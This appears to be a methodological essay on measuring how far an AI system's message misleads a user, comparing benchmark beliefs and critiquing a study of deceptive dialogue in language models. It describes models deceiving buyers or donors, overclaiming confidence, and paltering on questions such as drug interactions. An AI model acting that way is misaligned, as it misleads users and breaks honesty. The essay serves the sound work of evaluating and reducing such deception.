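# Choosing the Benchmark Belief for Measuring How Far a Message Misleads

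## How a message is scored by its effect on belief

A misleading message leaves its receiver with a less accurate belief than they would otherwise have held. People who test AI systems want to measure how far an answer misleads a user, and one way is to ask the user how probable they think a claim is before and after the answer. Whether a change in that probability is good or bad depends on the benchmark it is compared with. There are at least five possible benchmarks: the truth, what the sender believed, what all the evidence supports, what the receiver believed earlier, and what the receiver would have believed after a candid answer. The same message can be misleading by one of these benchmarks and informative by another.

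The sender is the party that gives the message, here often an AI system, and the receiver is the party whose beliefs the message changes.

### Lying and misleading

Scoring how far a message misleads requires looking at its effect on the listener's beliefs. Checking only whether the message is false comes closer to testing for lying, which is different. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) opens with the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. A lie that nobody believes is therefore still a lie, whereas deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief. Many philosophers add that deceiving must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without the intention. This broader word suits a measure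 for AI systems, because their intentions are hard to establish and may not exist in the ordinary sense.

Ordinary speakers seem to make a similar distinction. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, varying whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors made readers more inclined to call the statement a lie, and the speaker's belief that it was false had the largest effect. The factors did not include what the listener came to believe.

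A true statement can mislead. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and regulators often encounter commercial versions. Sobel (2023), *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, includes the case of an advertisement claiming that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. Kellogg could cite a study, but the US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim, while not literally false, was misleading because half of the children in the study showed no improvement.

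A false statement can also leave its audience well informed. Sellers inflate their claims and referees overpraise their candidates, but Sobel points out that a listener who expects this and discounts it may still form an accurate belief. Suppose every referee in a field raises the grade by one step, writing "good" for a fair candidate, "excellent" for a good one and "exceptional" for an excellent one. Each letter is literally false, but a reader who knows the custom recovers the right grade. A newcomer who writes "good" and means it hurts the candidate, because the reader will conclude that the candidate is only fair.

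*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) builds an economic model around this gap. The sender faces two penalties. The first grows with the distance between the report and what the shared language prescribes, and the second grows with the distance between what the receiver comes to expect and what the sender expects from private evidence. A higher penalty for lying makes reports less biased but also less informative, because the sender passes on more of the noise in the language itself, such as the loose link between ability and the grades and job titles on a résumé. A higher penalty for deception makes reports more informative and more biased, but the receiver can predict the bias and subtract it. This result depends on receivers who know the sender's incentives and correct for the bias accurately, and few users of an AI assistant are in that position. Still, it suggests that a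 developer who trains a system only against literal untruths should not assume that users' beliefs will improve.

### Beliefs as probabilities

A belief state here is the set of probabilities that a party assigns to the possible answers to a question. Probabilities matter because a message often changes how confident someone is in a belief without overturning it. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, gives the example of a big bet in poker, which may make an opponent fold even if it doesn't convince him that the bettor's hand is strong.

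Suppose a user who already takes one medicine asks an AI assistant whether a newly prescribed drug interacts with it. Before asking, the user puts the probability of an interaction at 0.40, which is their prior. The assistant correctly replies that the new drug's leaflet does not list the medicine. The user then lowers the probability to 0.20, which is their posterior, or belief after the message. The drug does in fact interact with the medicine.

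Bayes' rule describes how a rational receiver updates a belief after a message. The odds after the message equal the odds before it, multiplied by how probable the message was under one answer relative to the other. The user's odds on an interaction went from 2:3 to 1:4, so the user must have treated the reply as about 2.7 times as probable if the drugs are safe together as if they interact. Whether 2.7 is sensible depends on how often leaflets leave out real interactions, which the user may not know. A score on beliefs uses the user's final probability of 0.20, however well or badly the user reasoned.

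The next step is to turn a probability into a distance. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a paper on why speakers choose words like "around", uses surprisal, a standard quantity from information theory. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability a person had given to the answer that turns out to be right. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Someone who was certain of the right answer has a surprisal of zero. Our user's surprisal on learning of the interaction would be 1.32 bits before the conversation and 2.32 bits after it.

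This is the logarithmic score. Other scores, such as the Brier score, which uses squared errors, can rank the same messages differently. The rankings agree when the question is yes-or-no and the truth is the standard because, as Sobel notes, all beliefs can then be ordered by the probability they assign to the true answer.

### The score and its two choices

The user was 1.32 bits from the truth before the reply and 2.32 bits from it afterward. The message added the difference, 1 bit, so the assistant should be held responsible only for that.

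That subtraction requires two choices. The first is the target, *q*, the belief state that counts as correct and from which we measure the receiver's distance. The second is the comparison belief, *c*, the belief state the receiver would have held without this message or after a different one. The calculation just given used the truth as the target and the prior as the comparison belief. The receiver's belief after the message is *b*, and all three belief states assign a probability to every possible answer *x*.

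When the target is itself uncertain, there is no single right answer at which to read off the surprisal, so one averages over the answers with the target's probabilities as weights. The distance from the target to any belief *p* is then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* reaches it by asking how much more surprised a listener will be than the speaker when both learn the answer, averaged over what the speaker believes. (It is a distance only loosely speaking, since swapping the two belief states changes its value.) The misleadingness score is the distance after the message minus the distance at the comparison belief. The terms that contain only *q* cancel, which leaves

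$$\text{score} = D(q \,\|\, b) - D(q \,\|\, c) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log_2 \frac{c(x)}{b(x)}$$

A positive score means the message misled the receiver, and a negative score means it brought the receiver closer to the target. For the drug question, the truth puts probability 1 on an interaction, so only one term is nonzero and the score is log2(0.40/0.20) = 1 bit.

In the example of the letters of reference, a negative score means that a letter moves the reader toward the truth, and a positive score means that it moves the reader away. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of one third on each of the three real grades and, after reading a letter, puts 0.90 on the grade that the custom implies and 0.05 on each of the others. For a candidate who is in fact good, the customary "excellent" is literally false but scores −1.43 bits against the truth, while the newcomer's literally true "good" scores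 +2.74 bits.

A score of zero means that the message made no difference by the chosen standard. According to Sobel, any notion of deception must rule out deceiving a receiver who ignores what the sender says. The formula meets this requirement because such a receiver would hold the same belief after any message or none, so *b* and *c* are equal and every term is zero, however wrong the belief may be.

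A proof by Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, gives a reason to prefer this formula to others. They set four requirements for a measure of the information in a change of belief, judged from the standpoint of a third belief. The measure must be an average taken over the third belief, and it must add up across independent questions. It must be zero when the belief does not change, and it must never be negative when the new belief matches the third belief. They prove that only one form meets all four requirements: the average, over the third belief, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, times a constant that sets the units. The misleadingness score is that quantity with its sign reversed. The result depends on accepting the four requirements, and Duersch and Catanach suspect that looser versions would allow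 other theories.

Their demonstration uses a program that classifies images of handwritten digits. The program starts with a probability of 0.1 on each digit and, after seeing an image mislabeled as a three, moves to 0.952 on zero. Judged against the wrong label, this change of belief contains −7.11 bits of information. Judged against the corrected label, zero, the same change contains +3.25 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 3.02 bits in both cases because it compares only the program's earlier and later beliefs. It measures how far the belief moved, but not whether the move was an improvement. Measuring only how much a user's belief changed would likewise fail to show whether a message misled them.

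Scores add up along a conversation as long as the target stays fixed. If a second reply takes the user from 0.20 to 0.50, that step scores −1.32 bits, and the two replies together score −0.32, the same as a single move from 0.40 to 0.50. However, the truth-based score is infinite if the user comes away giving an interaction a probability of exactly zero. Duersch and Catanach connect this with a maxim that the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not exclude an outcome unless it is logically false. People do answer "0%" in surveys, and whoever processes the answers has to replace the zero with a small number. In the drug case, replacing 0% with 0.01 gives a score of 5.3 bits, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 8.6. Scores this large can dominate an average even if only a handful of people answer 0%.

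### Where the five benchmarks go

The five benchmarks are rivals only in part, because they usually fill different places in the formula.

| Benchmark | What it is | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Probability 1 on the correct answer | Target |
| Sender's posterior | What the sender believes at the time of speaking, given how it has read its evidence | Target |
| Full-information posterior | The belief that a stated body of evidence supports on a correct reading | Target |
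| Prior | What the receiver believed before the message | Comparison belief |
| Candid answer | What the receiver would have believed after a reply that states the sender's relevant belief, its uncertainty and its main grounds | Comparison belief |

An example shows why the truth should be the target and the prior the comparison belief. Suppose an interaction is real and the assistant's good answer raises the user's belief in it from 0.40 to 0.90. With the truth as target and the prior as comparison belief, the score is −1.17 bits, a clear improvement. If the prior is also the target, the score becomes +1.08 bits, and any reply that changed the user's belief would score above zero, because every departure from the prior counts as an error. If the truth is both the target and the comparison belief, the good answer scores +0.15 bits because it leaves the user short of certainty, and no answer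 could score below zero.

The second of these mistakes is one case of a more general pattern. Whenever the comparison belief equals the target, the subtracted distance is zero, and the score is just the receiver's distance from the target. Measures that seem to have no comparison belief often use the target implicitly. For example, the deception penalty in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model is the squared gap between the receiver's expectation and the sender's, with nothing subtracted. The sender is therefore penalized for all of the receiver's remaining ignorance, including ignorance that no available message could have removed. That may be reasonable if the sender could have passed on everything it knew, but this is a strong assumption for a two-line reply to a medical question.

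The table uses the word "usual" because the places are not fixed. If the user trusts the assistant completely and the assistant states its probability, the user will adopt that probability. The candid answer and the sender's posterior are then the same belief state, which can go in either column. Papers also combine the two columns in different ways. *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) uses a quantity that pairs the truth with the prior, while Sobel's definition of deception pairs the truth with the beliefs that another available message would have induced.

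For one receiver and one question, changing the target can reverse the order in which replies rank, but changing the comparison belief cannot. The logarithm in the score expands into a part that contains *q* and *c* and a part that contains *q* and *b*, and the message affects only the second part. Switching the comparison belief therefore adds the same amount to the score of every possible message. This moves the zero point, which can change whether a given reply counts as misleading, but it leaves the order of the replies unchanged. Two teams that disagree only about the comparison belief will still agree on which of two draft answers is better for this user, though they may disagree about whether either is acceptable. The ranking is less secure when scores from many users are averaged, because the added amount differs from user to user, and the choice of comparison belief can help or hurt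 a system that happened to talk to ill-informed users.

### What a target averages over

When the target is the truth, the sum reduces to one term, the logarithm of *c* over *b* at the correct answer. Finn and Lizier use this term with the opposite sign, the logarithm of posterior over prior, and call one event "misinformative" about another when their value is negative. For any target *q*, the score adds up the same term for every possible answer, weighted by *q*, so it equals the average truth-based score when the truth is drawn at random from *q*.

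The reply in the drug example has two possible truth-based scores. If the drug interacts with the medicine, the reply scores +1 bit. If it does not, the reply raised the user's belief in the right answer from 0.60 to 0.80 and scores log2(0.60/0.80), or −0.415 bits. The score against any target is a weighted average of these two numbers. A target that assigns 0.70 to an interaction gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−0.415), about 0.58 bits. A target of 0.40 gives 0.15 bits. The score reaches zero at a target of about 0.29, and below that the reply counts as informative.

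Choosing a target therefore means choosing whose uncertainty to average over. If the target is the truth, there is no uncertainty, and the score is the one for the correct answer. Using the sender's posterior averages the score over what the sender did not know, while using the full-information posterior averages it over what the evidence leaves open. In the drug case, people who disagree about the target can still agree on the scores of +1 and −0.415, which depend only on the user's two probabilities, and disagree only about how to weight them.

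It matters that the weights come from someone other than the receiver, because the score can never be positive when the receiver's posterior is the target. With the user's own new belief, 0.20, as the target, the score is −0.13 bits. Finn and Lizier credit two early information theorists, Woodward and Fano, with the underlying observation that the information an event provides, averaged over the beliefs it leads to, is never negative. A user who judges the conversation by the beliefs it produced will always conclude that it helped, so asking users whether an answer informed them is a poor check on whether it misled them.

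The average covers only the ways the world might be, given that this message went to this user and had this effect, so the user's two probabilities stay fixed while the truth varies. It does not describe what would have happened if the drug had been safe, because the assistant might then have written something else and the user might have reacted differently.

Duersch and Catanach prove that the result holds for any further evidence, not only for the final truth. The score under current beliefs equals the average of the scores one expects to assign after learning more. Suppose an assessor gives an interaction a probability of 0.70 and is waiting for a laboratory report that will raise this to 0.90 with probability two thirds or lower it to 0.30 with probability one third. The reply would score 0.86 bits after the first result and 0.01 after the second. Weighted by probability, these average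 0.58, the same as the score before the report. New evidence will change the score in a particular case, but an assessor with coherent beliefs has no reason to expect a better-informed target to give the message a higher or lower score on average.

This holds for any proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic one. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For any such rule, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) defines the divergence between two belief states as the expected difference in their scores when the outcome is drawn from the first. The misleadingness score subtracts two divergences that share a target, so the target's own score cancels again, leaving an average of scores against the truth, weighted by the target. A team that prefers the Brier score would get different numbers but face the same choice of weights.

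The result does not guarantee that the weights match the actual frequencies. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.70 to an interaction in each of a hundred conversations like this one, all of which lower the user's probability from 0.40 to 0.20, and the drugs turn out to interact in ninety of them. The average score is 0.58 bits when measured against the assistant's belief and 0.86 bits when measured against the truth. The two averages would have agreed if the drugs had interacted in seventy conversations, so the 0.28-bit gap comes entirely from the error in the assistant's probabilities.

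## Measuring against the truth

When the truth is the target, the misleadingness score measures how much accuracy the receiver gained or lost, regardless of what the sender knew or intended. In the drug example, the reply about the leaflet scores +1 bit whether the assistant had never heard of the interaction or was hiding it.

*Formalizing Deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar standard using an all-knowing observer, Judy. A police officer, Alice, questions a suspect, Bob, and has to convict him or let him go. Judy wants the right verdict as much as Alice does, but she also knows whether Bob is guilty and how everything he says or does affects Alice's decision. An observation counts as deceptive if Judy would rather Alice decided as though she had never made it. The post's standard applies to decisions and the misleadingness score applies to beliefs, but both use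 the truth as the target and compare against the person before the observation.

The post's author acknowledges that this has odd consequences. Suppose Bob is innocent and Alice gives his innocence a probability of 0.70. He truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, and she drops to 0.40, so the admission scores +0.81 bits. If he then invents an alibi that raises her probability to 0.80, the lie scores −1 bit. The author argues that Alice cares most about not reaching the wrong verdict, and that a single definition may be unable to track both her decision and whether Bob is knowingly lying. A commenter replied that Alice might reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when a lie would make her beliefs more accurate, and that the definition gives her no way to ask for this. The commenter is right, but a truth-based score measures the accuracy of Alice's beliefs,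 not Bob's honesty.

To apply this standard, testers must know the answer, as Judy does. This is easy when they write the facts of a task themselves, and feasible for questions with settled answers, such as whether two well-studied drugs interact. For forecasts, they have to wait for the outcome. Open scientific questions have no known answer, and on disputed political matters the testers would have to rule on the dispute themselves. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading messages in public discourse, instead compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one the available evidence warrants.

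### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, took the first approach and built tasks with known facts. They had one language model talk to another in four settings. In the first, a seller knows whether a house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighborhood is quiet, and tries to persuade a buyer to view it. In the second, a nutritionist advises a patient on which of five habits boost energy. In the third, a charity worker who knows five facts about the charity asks a potential donor to give up some or all of a $2 bonus. In the fourth, two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each can mislead the other about how much it values them.

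They code each fact as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A language model then reads the conversation and guesses what the listener believes about each fact, again as 1 or 0. The metric, which they call belief misalignment, is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\|\phi - b^{\,n}\|_1 - \|\phi - b^{\,0}\|_1\Big)$$

Here φ is the list of true facts, *b*⁰ is the listener's list of beliefs before the sender speaks, and *bⁿ* is the same list after the sender's *n* utterances. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, which is the number of wrong beliefs because the entries are ones and zeros. Belief misalignment is therefore the number of wrong beliefs at the end minus the number at the start, divided by the number of times the sender spoke. As in the drug example, the target is the truth and the comparison belief is the prior, but the distance is a plain difference instead of a logarithm.

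In one of their conversations, a buyer first believes that a house has all five features, but it lacks a garage and a basement. The seller corrects both beliefs over three utterances. The buyer goes from two wrong beliefs to none, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared this metric with four others. To see which best matched human ratings, they recruited 20 annotators to rate 60 conversations, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

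| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
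| Deception rating | Judge model's average rating of the utterances from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The last three metrics also depend on the truth, because the judge model was given the true facts. They are based on comparing those facts with what the sender said, while the first two metrics are based on what the listener came to believe.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training signal. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task with reinforcement learning, penalizing it when the buyer's beliefs ended up further from the truth. The best version scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. They report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception.

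### What the human ratings can settle

The gap between 0.788 and 0.738 is too small for 60 conversations to establish. With that sample size, the usual 95% intervals are about 0.67 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.788 and 0.60 to 0.84 for 0.738. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both correlations come from the same conversations and share some error. A test that allows for this needs the correlation between the two metrics, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not report. By a standard approximation, it would have to be above roughly 0.95 for the gap to be significant, and they present the house conversation above as a case where the two metrics disagree sharply. The lead of 0.788 over deception rating's 0.584 is more likely to be real.

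Deceptive regret makes no use of the truth. If it agrees with human raters nearly as well as a measure that does, most of the agreement may come from considering the listener's beliefs at all, and the case for measuring against the truth rests on a difference of 0.05. A better argument for using the truth is that deceptive regret, like any measure of how far beliefs move, counts a listener who learns from an honest seller as misled.

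The study also cannot show whether people judge deception against the truth or against what the sender believed. The sender's instructions contained the facts, so a seller who described a small house as spacious was both wrong and, as far as one can speak of a model's beliefs, saying something it had reason to think false. The two targets give the same score in every such conversation. Separating them would require senders with mistaken information. If raters called an honest but misinformed seller deceptive, that would favor the truth over the sender's belief as the target.

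If belief misalignment tracks deception, telling a model to lie should raise it and telling it to be honest should lower it. In the house task, the instruction to lie raised the score for three of the eight models, lowered it for four and left one unchanged. The instruction to be honest raised it for five. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may overcompensate with caveats. Ignoring the instruction to lie could explain an unchanged score, but it less easily explains why buyers would be better informed than with no instruction. Errors in the measurement could also produce this pattern, which is a further reason for caution.

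### Reading the scores

The scores of 0.11 and 0.49 are rescaled, as is the average of 0.41 that Abdulhai and colleagues found for eight models not instructed to deceive. They take this average as evidence that models deceive by default, but whether it is depends on which rescaled score represents no change in accuracy.

The paper's Appendix A.11 rewrites the formula as a sum over turns but does not explain the rescaling, though the likely positions of "no change" can still be worked out. In principle the raw score runs equally far above and below zero, so stretching that range evenly onto 0 to 1 would put "no change" at 0.5. According to the appendix, raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and stretching that range evenly would put "no change" at 0.67. The average rescaled score for that task was about 0.42, below both values, so if the rescaling was linear, the typical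 seller left the buyer with fewer wrong beliefs than before. The other three tasks are less certain because their raw ranges may differ.

Correlation with human ratings cannot help here, because it stays the same when a scale is shifted or stretched. The annotators' ratings could therefore support the ranking of the conversations without showing which ones made the listener worse off.

This does not rule out deception by the models. A seller who corrects two of the buyer's wrong beliefs and lies about a third feature will get a negative score, because the formula subtracts the useful information from the lie. Finding the lie requires scoring each feature separately.

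This makes the percentages hard to interpret. A reduction of 77.6% makes sense only if zero on the scale stands for no deception. If the range is −1 to 0.5, the scores of 0.49 and 0.11 correspond to raw scores of about −0.27 and −0.84. Both models would then have informed buyers, and the trained one would have corrected about three times as many wrong beliefs per utterance. That would be a substantial improvement, but it isn't the removal of three quarters of the deception. Abdulhai and colleagues also say on their project page that instruction-tuned models are as much as "43% away from the truth on average". But the formula measures a change in distance, so a listener who started far from the truth could still be far from it at a score of zero.

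The paper's other prominent figure is that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns. This matches the average deception count over the four tasks, so it appears to be simply the share of utterances that the judge model called deceptive.

Training also reduced the seller's task reward to 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model, a drop of about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice. Some loss is expected, since an honest seller will get fewer visits when the house lacks what the buyer wants. But a filtered form of supervised fine-tuning reached a belief misalignment of 0.25 with a reward of 0.52, a combination many developers would prefer.

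All these scores depend on a language model's guesses about what the listener believed, and two of the published examples suggest that the guesses can be wrong. In one, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of +0.25 to omissions of this kind. However, the recorded beliefs show that before the conversation began, the donor already thought the charity had helped 100 children, so the subtraction removes that error. The score is positive because of two new errors, neither of which follows from anything the worker said. By the end, the donor supposedly believes that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false in this example, and no longer believes in the planned community kitchen, even though the worker had been promoting it from the first reply.

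In the other example, a patient starts with correct beliefs about all five ways to boost energy and says that only protein appeals. The nutritionist's first reply is about protein. The patient's recorded beliefs then change to "only protein works", which exactly matches the patient's preferences, so the model may have recorded what the patient wanted instead of what the patient believed. This example also shows a risk of inventing facts for a task. Its "truth" is that cutting all carbohydrates boosts energy, and the nutritionist is marked as moderately deceptive partly for the conventional advice that carbohydrates are a primary source of energy. These are two conversations out of thousands, but the paper presents both as cases where the metric works well.

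Changing the model that reads the messages might change the results. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 for deception. Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them, and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. When all three models were tested as senders, GPT-5.5 ranked first with itself as the judge and last with Grok 4.3 as the judge. The judges decided whether a conversation broke a set of rules and did not estimate a listener's beliefs, so the effect on belief misalignment could be smaller or larger. Asking human receivers for their own probabilities would avoid the problem.

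### Overclaiming

Unlike the senders in these tasks, who knew the answers, an AI assistant is often unsure. It can then get a better truth-based score by claiming more than it knows.

Suppose the sender and the receiver both give a claim a probability of 0.50, but the sender presents it as nearly certain, and the receiver trusts the sender and moves to 0.95. The score is log2(0.50/0.95), or −0.93 bits, if the claim is true, and log2(0.50/0.05), or +3.32 bits, if it is false. An honest "it could go either way" would have left the receiver at 0.50 and scored zero, so when the claim is true, the overclaim scores as less misleading than the honest answer.

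A sender that gives its own claim a probability of 0.50 is realistic. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared how strongly models committed to an answer with the probability they gave it when asked. For Qwen and GLM on two benchmarks, commitment exceeded reported belief in every group of answers flagged as deceptive and in no group of unflagged ones. In the tests without an instruction to deceive, the two models gave their flagged answers average probabilities of 0.16 to 0.56 when asked outside the original conversation.

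Averaging over many questions makes habitual overclaiming visible. If half of such claims are true, the average score is 0.5 × (−0.93) + 0.5 × 3.32, or +1.20 bits, because a false claim harms the receiver far more than a true one helps. About 78% of the claims would have to be true for receivers to break even. On a single question, a sender who overclaims in this way has an even chance of getting a negative score and so looking informative. The chance of a negative total falls to about 5% over ten questions and 0.6% over twenty.

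These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a hundred users ask the same question and the sender's guess happens to be right, all hundred conversations will score well, but their average will be no more trustworthy than a single score. The relevant sample size is the number of different questions. Because a single answer can score well by luck, selecting the best-scoring answers individually, whether to praise them or to train on them, will include lucky overclaims along with well-informed answers.

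Averaging works only with a suitable measure of distance. The table compares three of them on the same overclaim, from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Distance from the truth | Claim true | Claim false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.93 | +3.32 | +1.20 |
| Squared (Brier) | −0.25 | +0.65 | +0.20 |
| Absolute, as in belief misalignment | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |

The first two are proper scoring rules and give the overclaim a positive average. With the absolute distance, the gain and the loss cancel, so the average is the same as for an honest answer. The problem is worse when the claim is slightly more likely than not. If the sender and receiver both start at 0.60, and 60% of such claims are true, moving the receiver to 0.95 has an average score of −0.07 by absolute distance, which counts as informative, and +0.80 bits by the logarithmic rule. Pushing the receiver to full certainty in the more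 probable answer always gets the best average score by absolute distance. Training an uncertain assistant on this measure would therefore teach it to overclaim.

Using the absolute distance did no harm in the house task, because the sender knew every fact. But recording beliefs as 1 or 0 would have hidden the problem anyway, since a buyer whose belief rose from 0.60 to 0.95 would be recorded as 1 both times. To extend belief misalignment to uncertain senders, researchers should record probabilities and replace the absolute distance with a proper scoring rule.

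### Honest error

An honest error is a candid answer based on a false belief. Suppose an assistant consults an outdated database, concludes that two drugs are probably safe together, and tells the user so, along with its doubts. The drugs do interact, but the user's probability of an interaction falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is +2 bits, the same as if the assistant had known about the interaction and lied with the same effect.

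There are good reasons to count this as misleading. The user is equally likely to take the wrong pills in either case. A truth-based score also avoids having to establish what an AI system believes, which is difficult. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, includes a category of "behavioral deception" for misleading outputs that arise from training or statistical regularities without any goal that deception would serve. A developer also has less reason to update the database if the system is excused whenever it sincerely believes its answer.

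One objection to measuring against the truth is that "deceptive" sounds like an accusation, and many philosophers reserve the word for intentional acts. This objection is partly about naming, and we can call the result a loss of accuracy instead. A more practical objection is that a dishonest system and a badly informed one need different fixes. More reliable data will help the assistant with the outdated database, but it may only make a dishonest assistant better at choosing its lies.

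Another objection is that some errors are unavoidable. If a sender is perfectly calibrated, exactly 90% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.90 are true. When receivers start at 0.50 and adopt the sender's 0.90, the score is −0.85 bits for each true claim and +2.32 bits for each false one. A tester who counts the share of answers with a positive score would conclude that this sender misleads people 10% of the time, although no one with the same evidence could have done better. The average score is −0.53 bits, which correctly shows that receivers benefited. The average can't be positive for any calibrated sender whose receivers adopt its stated probability. This is a strong reason to report averages and to be wary of "misleading rates" that count single cases.

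Receivers do not always adopt what they hear, and a truth-based score counts their mistakes against the sender. An assistant that gives a correct answer will score as misleading if people misread it. In the experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved against the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, including about 75% of the trials where they had misunderstood that position and 13% of the others.

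*When Truth Misleads* (2026) tested whether accurate corrections bring people closer to the truth, using 45 participants and three claims. Those who received conventional fact-checks moved away from the truth by an average of 0.39 points on the study's belief scale. The shift was not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to show that fact-checks backfire. But a measurement of a message's effect on people can be very noisy, even when the testers know the truth.

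Averaging also doesn't resolve the most important ambiguity, which is whether an assistant is mistaken or exaggerating. Suppose two assistants both tell users that each of a set of claims is 95% likely, but only half of the claims are true. The first assistant believes what it says and is badly overconfident, while the second privately gives each claim a probability of 0.50 and exaggerates. If both move users from 0.50 to 0.95, both average +1.20 bits. Asking more questions won't separate them as long as the truth is the target, because they differ in what they believed when they spoke.

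## Measuring against what the sender believes

Using the sender's posterior as the target separates dishonesty from ignorance, even in a single conversation. The two assistants both told users a claim was 95% likely, but the message scores −0.71 bits against the overconfident assistant's belief and +1.20 bits against the 0.50 that the exaggerating assistant privately held. This target also works for forecasts and open scientific questions, because testers don't need to know whether the claim is true.

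Measuring against the sender's belief also detects attempts to deceive that happen to move the user toward the truth. Suppose an assistant thinks a drug interaction has a probability of only 0.10, but raises a user's estimate from 0.40 to 0.80 in order to sell a consultation. The drugs do interact. The message scores −1 bit against the truth, because it happened to make the user's belief more accurate, but +1.33 bits against what the assistant believed.

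Sobel, discussing lying, observes that the sender's belief can differ from the objective truth only if the sender can have statistically inaccurate beliefs. In his basic model the two always match, because the sender observes the state of the world. He adds that anyone enforcing a law against lying would want an objective standard. For a sender that is uncertain but well calibrated, the two benchmarks differ on each question but agree on average. The choice of benchmark matters most for a sender that is often wrong without knowing it, as many AI systems are.

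### Expected surprise

On one criterion for deception, Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she sees it. Surprise is measured as surprisal, so she meets the criterion if the misleadingness score is positive when averaged over her own uncertainty about the world. This is the averaging result from the first section, with Alice's probabilities as the weights. She must also average over what Bob might believe now and how he might react, since she cannot observe either directly. The criterion doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a system that chose messages purely for their predicted effect on people could meet it without aiming to cause false beliefs.

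The criterion is about what Alice expects, but a tester usually measures what happened to Bob. If an assistant gives a clear warning and the user misreads it, the measured score can be positive even though the assistant expected to inform the user. To apply the criterion strictly, the tester would have to ask the assistant to predict the user's reaction as well as state its own belief.

A different problem arises when the receiver knows more than the sender. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant what is in a new drug, and both start out giving an interaction a probability of 0.20. The assistant lists the ingredients correctly. The pharmacist recognizes one of them and raises the probability to 0.90. Measured against the assistant's belief of 0.20, the honest list scores +1.97 bits, as if it had badly misled the pharmacist, even though the pharmacist learned something from it.

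The mistake is to keep the assistant's probabilities fixed whatever the pharmacist concludes. Suppose the assistant expects the pharmacist to reach 0.90 in a fifth of such conversations and to drop to 0.025 in the rest, and expects both conclusions to be well calibrated. Scoring every outcome against a fixed 0.20 gives an average of +0.69 bits. If the assistant instead allows for the pharmacist being more likely to say 0.90 when there is an interaction, its expected score is −0.49 bits. Expected surprise therefore gives the sensible answer, unlike plain distance from the sender's belief. The two measures agree for a lay user who knows nothing the assistant doesn't.

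### Which distance Eilat and Neeman charge for

Economists have also modeled senders whose incentives depend on how their messages affect the receiver's beliefs. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) assume that dishonesty reduces the sender's utility only to the extent that it distorts what the receiver believes. If Alice and Bob are standing outdoors at midday and she tells him it is midnight, she loses no utility because he won't believe her.

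This may sound like a penalty on the gap between the receiver's belief and the sender's, but they charge for a different distance. In an equilibrium of their model, the receiver expects a particular message in each situation. If the sender is expected to send *m* and sends *m′* instead, the cost is

$$c = \alpha \cdot d(p_{m'},\, p_m)$$

Here *p* with the subscript *m′* is the belief the receiver forms, *p* with the subscript *m* is the belief the expected message would have produced, and α sets the size of the penalty for deception. The formula does not include the sender's own belief. The distance *d* must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which rules out the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

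In their opening example, a receiver gives a claim a probability of one third and will act only if that rises to at least one half. The sender knows whether the claim is true and wants the receiver to act either way. If deception costs nothing, the receiver has no reason to listen. If the cost equals the resulting difference in the receiver's probability, the sender can credibly reveal the truth, because a false message would gain the sender 1 and cost 1.

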